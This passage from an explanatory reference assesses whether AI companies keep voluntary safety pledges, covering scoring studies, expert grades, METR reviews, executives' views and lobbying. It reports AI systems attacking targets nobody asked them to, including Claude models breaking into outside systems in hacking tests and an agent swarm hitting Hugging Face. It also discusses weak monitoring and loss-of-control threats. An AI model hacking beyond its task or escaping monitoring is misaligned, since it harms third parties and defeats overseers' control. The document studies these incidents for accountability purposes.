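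For most signatories, the failure alone would lead to little more than awkward questions. Falsely claiming to comply would be riskier for the company than admitting that it was late. If it announced on 5 January that it met every requirement of the accord, it would be making a false statement of fact. California could treat that as a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, the FTC could treat it as deception, and investors could sue if the shares fell when the truth came out.

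The lack of an external audit could also matter years later. If one of the company's AI agents damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue for negligence and point out that the industry's leaders had agreed that responsible development includes external audits. The company would have to explain why it thought it could do without one. The hospital would still have to persuade the court that an audit would probably have caught the fault.

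### Whether a broken promise costs anything

Critics of voluntary commitments often argue that companies can break them without penalty. The missed deadline partly supports this view, since a company that misses a date and admits it would probably pay nothing. But corporate lawyers often warn that anything a company says about safety may be used against it in a lawsuit. Florida's case supports that warning, because the state alleges that statements about safety testing were deceptive, with penalties of up to $10,000 for each deception.

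The law mostly punishes companies for lying about what they have done, and only occasionally for failing to do what they promised. A general statement such as "We value safety" creates almost no legal risk. A specific promise such as "We will hire an auditor by 31 December" creates a little. A claim about something already done, such as "An auditor has approved our controls", can create a great deal if it is false.

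More specific statements therefore carry more legal risk, which gives companies a reason to promise less. A careful lawyer would change "will" to "aim to", "every model" to "models where appropriate", and a date to "in due course". The White House Accord's timetable already uses "aim to" for its board meetings. The California ruling made Nike more liable for what it said about its factories, so the company held back its next corporate responsibility report and didn't publish another until 2005.

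It is harder to show that legal risk has weakened AI commitments. Anthropic dropped its promise to halt regardless of what its rivals did only weeks after California's law began to make frameworks enforceable. But at the same time it added Risk Reports, which gave lawyers more statements to examine. That would have made little sense if its main motive had been fear of lawsuits.

A law can counter the incentive to promise less by setting a minimum. California law specifies which subjects a large developer's framework must cover, so the developer can't avoid legal risk by publishing nothing, but it can still fill the framework with weak promises. The EU's code is stricter about the content, and the AI Act applies even to companies that refuse to sign the code. Chip companies have no such minimum for what they promise about their customers, so their safest legal course is to say as little as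 possible.

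## How to check whether commitments were kept

Companies rarely announce that they have broken a commitment, so outsiders have to check. The most thorough check so far is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scores all sixteen signatories of the 2023 commitments on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. Anyone can apply the same procedure to a newer pledge, provided they know where it can give wrong results.

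### From eight promises to 30 questions

The researchers worked roughly like this:

1. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the wording of the text. The commitment to protect model weights became three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it runs a program to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it.
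2. They wrote criteria for a "yes". For weights, general cloud security did not count, because the company had to describe protection for the weights themselves. A bug bounty, which rewards people who report flaws, did not count as red-teaming by outside experts.
3. They chose each company's flagship model at the end of 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 or Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, and applied the indicators about models to it.
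4. They collected what the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, including policies, technical reports and blog posts. They ignored leaks, press reports and other people's analysis.
5. Two researchers separately gave each company a 1 or a 0 on each indicator. They disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, almost a quarter, and the whole team then settled those.

The researchers gave a 1 if they found good enough public evidence and a 0 if they did not. A 0 can therefore mean either that the company did nothing or that it published nothing about what it did.

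The researchers checked companies' claims that they had kept their commitments. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material on what its models can and cannot do. The researchers counted that as public reporting instead, because the promise to share information covered more than what is already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty but never said that the bounty covered its AI systems, so it got no point.

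Disagreement on a quarter of the scores is a lot for yes-or-no questions, and vague promises caused much of it. For example, it is unclear what a company must do to have "protected children". Meta got that point for working with two child protection organizations, although encryption on its apps prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers also refined their criteria as they went along. Anyone applying the method to the White House Accord should write down the criteria before looking at any company.

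### Who scored what

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77%, Microsoft at 73%, and Amazon and Meta at 67% each. IBM scored 53% and Nvidia 50%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The average was 53%.

The six highest-scoring companies were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time. Each scored at least 60%, and they averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Membership itself could earn a company two of the 30 points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a body that shares information on risks, which accounts for about 7 of the 34 percentage points between the groups. Most of the remaining gap is probably because the members build the kind of model that the commitments describe.

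All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which also helps them advertise the models. None met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared unpublished information with the government.

The weakest result was on the security of model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, Google and Amazon each met one, and no company met all three. These low scores are worrying because stolen weights cannot be recalled. But companies have a good reason to keep quiet about their defenses, so a low score can mean either that a company's security is weak or that it doesn't describe its security in public.

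### Rebuilding Nvidia's score

Nvidia's 50% looks like an average result from an average company. The 15 points behind it tell a more complicated story.

| Commitment | Points | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 2 of 3 | Nvidia has an internal team and joined a public testing event in 2023, but did not show that it tests for all the listed risks |
| Information sharing | 1 of 4 | It belongs to a US government consortium on AI safety |
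| Security of model weights | 0 of 3 | It sells security services to customers but does not clearly disclose using them on its own models |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 0 of 2 | The researchers found no evidence |
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 of 4 | Its flagship model makes neither, so it got the points by default |
| Public reporting | 6 of 7 | It published abilities, limits and test results, but no tests for CBRN weapons |
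| Research on risks to society | 1 of 4 | It released a free toolkit for building safer chatbots |
| Society's greatest challenges | 1 of 3 | It works with partners on healthcare and climate models |

The four default points don't reflect Nvidia's conduct. Without them, Nvidia has 11 points out of 26, or 42%. Because of the default, nobody checked whether Nvidia marks the output of its other models, some of which generate images and video.

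The point for outside red-teaming is also doubtful. Nvidia earned it by taking part in the 2023 event, but the researchers were scoring Nemotron-4 340B, which came out in June 2024, so it was not the model tested in 2023.

The three indicators on weights are harder to judge. Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, and theft is no longer a concern once anyone can download them. But Nvidia still needs to protect those weights before publication, along with the weights of any model it doesn't publish. The indicators therefore apply to Nvidia, but they matter less for it than for OpenAI, which keeps the weights of its best models private.

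Wang and colleagues gave Palantir, which sells data analysis software, all three points because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. They therefore report two averages for weight security, 17% if Palantir gets zero and 23% if it gets all three points. Nvidia wrote in 2025 that it was not developing frontier models either. If they had made the same allowance for it, Nvidia's score would have risen to 18 out of 30, or 60%.

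Nvidia's score can therefore be anywhere from 42% to 60% without any change in what the company did. A ten-point gap between two companies in different businesses is weak evidence that one behaved better than the other. Comparisons between model developers can be rough too. Microsoft's score depends partly on Phi-4, its own small model, although its Copilot products relied heavily on OpenAI's models.

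Some indicators suit Nvidia well. It trains and publishes models, so it is fair to ask the company to test them for dangerous abilities and report the results. A bug bounty would be especially useful because anyone can download a Nemotron model and attack it on their own computer.

None of the 30 indicators is about selling chips. Nvidia could have scored 100% while its processors went to smugglers. A set of indicators for a supplier of computing power would ask questions such as these:

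- Does the company publish how it checks buyers and the places where its chips will run?
- Does it report how many orders it has refused or suspended, and why?
- Does it say what it does when it finds that a customer has passed chips on?
- Does anyone outside the company test these checks?

The 2023 commitments never mentioned chip sales, so a "no" would not mean that Nvidia had broken a promise. An investor or an official would still learn more about Nvidia's influence on AI from that answer than from the point it received for work on healthcare and climate models. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges set out different duties for companies in different parts of the supply chain.

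### Which companies published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because the companies promised to publish safety frameworks by a fixed date. Twenty companies eventually signed. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted twelve published frameworks, from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Cohere, Naver, G42 and Magic.

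The other eight signatories are IBM, Samsung, Mistral AI, Zhipu, Inflection AI, MiniMax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. IBM and Samsung are the only large technology or chip companies still missing from METR's count. Both published other documents, but METR did not include them. Apple, AMD, Intel, Qualcomm, Broadcom and TSMC have no such framework either, but they have not broken this promise because they never signed it.

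METR's year-old count is still the latest full one. Several companies have since revised or replaced their published commitments, so getting a current count means checking each company's site and saving a dated copy.

Counting documents also overstates compliance, because the companies promised to set risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. In METR's tables, only six of the twelve frameworks contain thresholds and conditions for halting both release and development: those of Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and G42. Amazon's and xAI's frameworks lack conditions for halting development, and Nvidia's lacks thresholds and conditions for halting release.

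Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, but only six of those frameworks had all three central elements. That second number may now be lower, because Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer requires the company to stop regardless of what its rivals do, and Meta has replaced the text that METR read.

### What expert graders see

Someone has to judge whether one company's framework is much better than another's, because a count of documents cannot show this. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies in July on 37 indicators, using public material and a questionnaire that the companies could fill in.

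| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral AI | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" is about whether a company could keep control of much more capable AI. Nobody got better than a D+ for it.

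Meta received two-thirds of the points for the White House commitments and a D+ here. The two results don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and questions. But they show that a company can score better on whether it has published something than on whether experts think it is good enough.

The graders also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain limits. The White House study was not designed to find such retreats. A company that publishes a safety framework and later weakens it would keep its point in a simple count. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the retreats as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

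Grades are limited by the graders' views. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Its panel includes Stuart Russell and the heads of two advocacy groups. Someone who thinks the danger is remote would probably have given higher marks for existential safety. The panel's findings about policy changes are more reliable, because readers can check them against the old and new texts.

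The index is also little help with most of the companies in this reference, because it did not grade Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Apple, IBM or Samsung.

### What a reviewer inside the company sees

Anthropic published Risk Reports in February and August 2026, within the interval it had promised. Checking the publication dates is enough to confirm that it kept to this schedule, but not that the reports are correct.

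METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which drew on material the public cannot see, concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used Anthropic's internal version of the section, which covers models acting against their developers' intentions when the stakes are high. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of what the models could do, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. Examples that Anthropic had left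 out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

No outsider could have found that last problem by reading Anthropic's website. Every method that relies on published documents has the same limit, because companies choose which examples to publish.

Inside access has limits too. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR received much more data for a later assessment and reached a less reassuring conclusion. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

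The public cannot follow all the reasoning behind that conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know that important evidence is missing.

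METR's independence is in dispute. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

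The objection that METR lacks authority is sound, since it sees only what Anthropic agrees to show it. Still, METR has twice published conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic. Its criticisms deserve more trust than its reassurances, because a friendly reviewer has no obvious reason to invent faults.

Preparing for an outside review can also uncover problems before the review begins. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during hacking tests. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

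Only a few companies have given METR inside access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot on the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia did not.

Access does not help much if the company's claim is too vague to be proved wrong. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of auditing is ahead of the science, because companies do not make standardized safety claims that someone could confirm or refute. An auditor can check in an afternoon whether an outside expert tested a model before release, but checking a claim that "the risk is low" may take months and still end in a best guess.

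### How scores mislead

Of the eight White House commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company could keep the other seven without telling anyone and score zero on them. It is fairer to use three marks: "kept", "broken" and "not known". Most of Nvidia's 15 zeros would then become "not known", including those for the security of its model weights.

If a company promised to publish, as IBM and Samsung did in Seoul, publishing nothing should count against it. Refusing to answer a journalist's simple question is also some evidence against a company. A company can remove much of the doubt by listing its promises with the evidence beside each one. Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic for a page that does this.

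It is a mistake to credit a company with a practice just because the company has described it. Anthropic has long described its classifiers for dangerous content, and a checker would reasonably have given it credit for them. Then its August report disclosed a gap in the classifiers that no one at the company had noticed for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company's description of its safeguards had been wrong, though it was given in good faith.

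Anyone checking a commitment can ask for results as well as a policy. For a bug bounty, that might be how many flaws outsiders reported and how many the company fixed. For a safety framework, it might be the most recent model whose release was delayed to meet the framework's requirements.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cutoff. The researchers suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better, so the gap may not mean that the first group took the pledge more seriously. Companies are quickest to sign a promise that requires little change, so a high score may show that the pledge described what they were already doing.

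### What would show that a pledge changed anything

The first step is to check whether the company acted before or after it made the commitment. OpenAI launched its bug bounty in April 2023, three months before it signed the White House commitments, so the commitments cannot have caused it. Microsoft and Google extended their bounties to AI products in October 2023, three months after signing. This is better evidence that the commitments had an effect, but both companies had recently launched chatbots and might have wanted help finding flaws anyway.

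Comparing signatories with similar companies that did not sign would help show whether a pledge changed what companies did. Imagine that neither ten signatories nor ten similar non-signatories have a bug bounty when the pledge begins. If seven signatories and six non-signatories have one a year later, the pledge probably made little difference. If seven signatories and only one non-signatory have one, the pledge is a likely explanation, although the signatories may have been more willing to start one anyway. The White House study scored only signatories. xAI and Mistral AI, which had not signed, would have made a useful comparison.

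Another clue is whether a commitment cost the company money. In October 2026 Dario Amodei replied to Nathan Calvin, a critic who had listed Anthropic's retreats on safety. Amodei listed safety measures that had cost the company money, such as strict filters on biological questions and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* and accepts that the measures were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to adopt several of them.

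When a company takes an expensive measure, it shows that it is willing to give something up. The measure is evidence about whether the company kept a particular pledge only if that pledge required it. For example, Anthropic turned away Chinese customers, but no joint pledge required it to do so.

The best evidence that a company kept a commitment would be a decision it made differently because of that commitment. OpenAI's two-week training pause in August 2026 comes close, but the Hugging Face break-in gave the company a reason to stop apart from its safety framework. To separate the two reasons, an outsider would need to see the plan as it stood before the test results came in, the safety team's advice, and the record of who changed the schedule. An external auditor could ask for all three.

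The White House Accord can be tested again in January 2027, when each of the six signatories should be able to name an external auditor. If Anthropic names METR, little of that can be credited to the accord, because Amodei had already committed the company to embedded outside evaluators earlier in September. Google, Meta and OpenAI had already let METR in for the spring pilot, so an outside audit would be a bigger change for Nvidia. The evidence that the accord had an effect would be stronger still if Nvidia then published the findings and held back a model until it had fixed the problems the auditor found.

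## How to compare executives' statements with those of model developers

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said publicly that a company should hold back a product that isn't ready. Company leaders say much more in interviews, essays and speeches than their companies promise in writing. These remarks are rarely enforceable, but they show a leader's position, and anyone can compare them with the company's lobbying and the models it releases.

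The table compares twelve leaders on the same five questions. Answers are from 2026 unless another year is given. A dash means that there is no clear reported answer, which is different from a "no".

| Leader | Could AI cause catastrophe? | Should companies pace development? | Should law bind developers? | Who answers for harm? | Is self-policing enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | No chance that it ends the world by 2030 (September) | No, but hold back what isn't ready (September) | No new laws (September) | – | Nearly: he also backs outside auditors (September) |
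| Lisa Su, AMD | – | – | – | – | – |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | – | – | – | – | – |
| Brad Smith, Microsoft | – | – | Yes, if Microsoft's signature on the Paris Call speaks for him (November) | – | No, on the same evidence |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | A system could escape control (2025) | He would stop work on such a system (2025) | – | – | – |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | The risk is fairly high, but people will act to contain it (2025) | – | – | – | – |
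| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Yes, through misuse or loss of control (February) | Yes, if others do too (January) | Yes, "smart regulation" (February) | – | – |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | – | – | – | – | The White House Accord is "a start" (September) |
| Andy Jassy, Amazon | – | – | – | – | – |
| Elon Musk, xAI and SpaceX | – | Welcomed Amodei's proposal (September) | – | – | – |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Yes, but good choices can make the risk very small (November) | Yes, without a full pause (September) | Yes (November) | Developers that fail to take reasonable care (November) | No (November) |
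| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Yes, if people lose control (November) | Yes, through limits that all developers share (November) | Countries should adopt shared standards (September) | – | No: he backs auditors and shared standards (September) |

Only Amodei has a clear answer on who should pay for harm. The signatories of the White House Accord agreed that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, but that doesn't settle who compensates a hospital if an AI agent shuts down its computers.

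The table has no answers from Su, Nadella or Jassy. Their companies sell chips or computing power to developers, so they have little to gain from telling those customers how fast to work.

Several others have changed their minds. Altman told Congress in 2023 that a new agency should license powerful models. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous, and by September 2026 he was asking the UN Security Council for shared standards. Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause, then launched xAI that July. In 2017 Zuckerberg called doomsday warnings about AI irresponsible.

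### Huang's case for speed

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang thinks safety is part of making AI work, so safety and AI should advance together. On 15 September he told a conference in San Francisco that innovation and safety are not alternatives and that AI needs no new laws, according to *黄仁勋再次发声反对AI减速* (2026) from the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻). Later that week he said AI companies should develop the technology "as fast as we can", a phrase in the headline of CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*. He added that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*.

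The argument is roughly that a model that does things its developer doesn't want is a defective product, so the developer has every reason to fix it. Fixing it takes engineers, money and better tools, and many of those tools are themselves AI. On this view, slowing development would also delay the models that could find flaws in other models. On a podcast in January, Huang said that constant talk about the end of the world scares people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. The Korea Daily's *Jensen Huang — AI Safety and Development Must Accelerate Together* (2026) describes him as rejecting the "myth" that AI must slow down to be safe.

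Huang does accept limits on AI labs. He told the journalist Ezra Klein that labs that can't control their models shouldn't ship them, and he supported outside auditors (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*). He went further in remarks reported by TechSpot (*Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut*), saying that a lab with no way to contain its experiments should close, which would lose Nvidia a customer.

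The rule "Don't ship the product" would not have protected Hugging Face, because the OpenAI model that broke into its systems was unreleased. The break-in also harmed a company other than the developer, which weakens the argument that self-interest is enough to make developers careful. Huang's rule about closing labs covers experiments, but without a new law the lab itself would decide whether it had lost control.

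Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, presents Huang's position as hardening. In August he said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control, and in September he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. The two statements are compatible if Huang believes that the labs are in control. The estimate of zero is harder to defend, and the difference between zero and very small matters a lot, because a one-in-a-thousand chance would mean an expected loss of about eight million lives. The estimate also covers only the end of the world by 2030, so someone could accept it and still worry about 2032, or about an attack that shuts down hospitals without ending the world.

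### Amodei's case for pacing

In January 2026, Amodei wrote in a long essay on AI's dangers that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, was unrealistic. He saw room for only a slight slowdown, if export controls kept authoritarian countries behind. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

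By September, Amodei wanted the industry to slow the rate at which models improve, and he gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. He fears that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun anyone's ability to understand the results. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The swarm did little damage, but he thinks that in six to twelve months a more capable one, just as badly aligned, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

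Amodei also explains why he rejected a pause in 2023. Models at the time could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone in a serious way, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the problems researchers need to study, and he thinks another year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

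He proposes three steps. First, each developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Second, developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevents this. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how one company can influence the others. Anthropic asks the people it hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He writes that other companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations, and he calls this a "race to the top". It works best for the leading company, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. He still opposes a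 full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

He no longer thinks example is enough, because a single careless company could endanger everyone even if all its rivals were careful. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wants from a federal law:

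- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or begins using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents;
- compulsory testing by government agencies or organizations they license, with a government power to block both releases and internal work;
- embedded evaluators at every frontier developer;
- a speed limit that prevents AI from improving itself without people, such as a waiting period before a new model may help build its successors;
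- a limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that obeying such a law should not shield a company from lawsuits, and that companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees, but objects that Amodei's essay asserts its basic premise, that good choices can make the risks very small, without arguing for it. If careful work is not enough for AI much more capable than people, a company that leads by example is leading everyone towards the danger.

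Huang and Amodei would both close a lab that couldn't build AI safely, but they disagree about whether safety work can speed up as much as everything else. If AI doubled the speed of all computer-based research, a new model might take three months to build instead of six. If checking a model for hidden problems were also computer work, the check would speed up too, and Huang would be right that nobody needs to slow down. But if the check required people to watch the model in use for four months, the next model would be finished before the check was.

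The evidence on acceleration favors Amodei, because METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. His forecast of an internet takeover within a year is his own judgment, and much less evidence supports it.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. They want to keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarizes two principles. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a developer must show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never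 build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same.

They suggest perplexity as a shared measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A better model might score 4. Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute, provided everyone tests on the same text and no model has seen it in training. But it doesn't measure how a model compares with people or whether people can monitor it, and OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitoring. Someone would have to work out the score at which people can no longer monitor a model.

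The post leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a developer that ignored it. The basic idea goes back to at least May 2023, when Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers could agree to limit how much capabilities grow each year. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reported that they wanted the public to decide the limits democratically. OpenAI's emphasis has shifted since. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* stressed spreading AI's power widely, with human control as a condition. In September, Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). He also said that pacing doesn't mean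 stopping innovation, as Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

Anthropic asks for much more in its essays than in the confidential draft bill it had been showing to lawmakers, which Politico published on 16 October. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

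The word "imminent" is hard to apply to a model that nobody outside the company has used. Suppose evaluators think a new model has a one in ten chance of enabling a $5 billion cyberattack within two years. That finding is alarming, but a company's lawyer could fairly argue that the attack is not imminent, because it may never happen and its date is unknown.

Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill drew an angry reaction. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and argues that it might make preventing a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. Hashim thinks Anthropic put its business interests ahead of safety. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked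 AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft translated the company's June policy framework into legal language for a few congressional offices. He said it left out some things Anthropic wanted, and that the ideas on pacing were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that a draft bill never includes everything a company wants, but objects that it shows lawmakers what the company would settle for.

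Six weeks later, Amodei's second essay took a different position on most of these points.

| Question | Draft bill, October | Amodei's essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| When may the government block a model? | When it can show an imminent catastrophic risk | When the model presents an unacceptable risk to the public, after a defined procedure |
| Who tests the model? | Evaluators who register but need no license | Government agencies or organizations they license |
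| What about state laws? | It would override some of them | States should be free to go further in most areas |
| Does it limit the speed of progress? | No | Yes, for self-improvement and across the industry |

The essay may show that the criticism worked, or that Anthropic asks for more in public than it expects to get in private. A revised bill would settle the question. If it keeps the word "imminent" and still allows unlicensed evaluators, the October draft reflected what Anthropic wants better than the essay did.

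### Lobbying, campaign money and filings

Companies whose leaders say little in public may still lobby Congress. In June 2025, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted the ban down 99 to 1. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued against the ban in the New York Times, and the company endorsed California's Senate Bill 53 that September, before it became law.

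An earlier California bill, Senate Bill 1047, is a useful test because it would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it in 2024. After lawmakers softened the bill, Anthropic concluded that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks. Musk supported it even though it would have covered xAI, and his support is better evidence of what he believes than his friendly response to Amodei's essay. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

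OpenAI's record on campaign money is harder to reconcile with its statements. Brockman, who co-wrote the November post on limits, is one of the main funders of Leading the Future, a political group that wants a single light national framework and opposes state AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. The money is Brockman's own, not OpenAI's, and someone can consistently support limits while preferring one federal set to fifty state ones. Still, a voter who read the November post would not guess that Brockman had helped pay for a campaign against a safety law's sponsor.

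In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The donation fits what Amodei says, but it also means a company is paying to elect the people who will write its rules. The New York Times reported the same month that Meta had put $65 million into state elections to support candidates friendly to the industry. Zuckerberg has called the White House Accord a start, but he could say that without wanting anything to follow it.

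Executives' statements can also be compared with their companies' securities filings. Anthropic warned investors about existential risks to humanity. Nvidia warns in its annual reports that concerns about the responsible use of AI could damage its own reputation and lead to liability. Neither company's warnings contradict what its chief executive says. Lawyers include such warnings to protect the company, so the warnings are weak evidence that managers are worried. Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November is more informative because it contains a specific claim. The company said that it had met its own threshold for AI that greatly speeds up research, and that it based this judgment on the progress it expected rather than on what current models had done.

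### What developers have held back

On the day he published his second essay, Amodei announced several measures that slowed Anthropic's work. The company postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that it had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. More than 100 technical staff were moving to safety and security work. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

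Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on improving future models. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The newspaper's Reuters report attributes the difference to investor pressure and the race between labs.

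Suppose a developer finishes a new frontier model every 90 days. With a 14-day wait, it can use each model for 76 days to help build the next one. A 60-day wait leaves 30 days, and a 90-day wait leaves none. Researchers could also keep using the previous model during the wait, so 14 days would slow Anthropic only slightly. Amodei can reasonably reply that he recommended the longer wait for everyone and that a company acting alone would fall behind. He calls the 14 days an experiment and says the period may grow.

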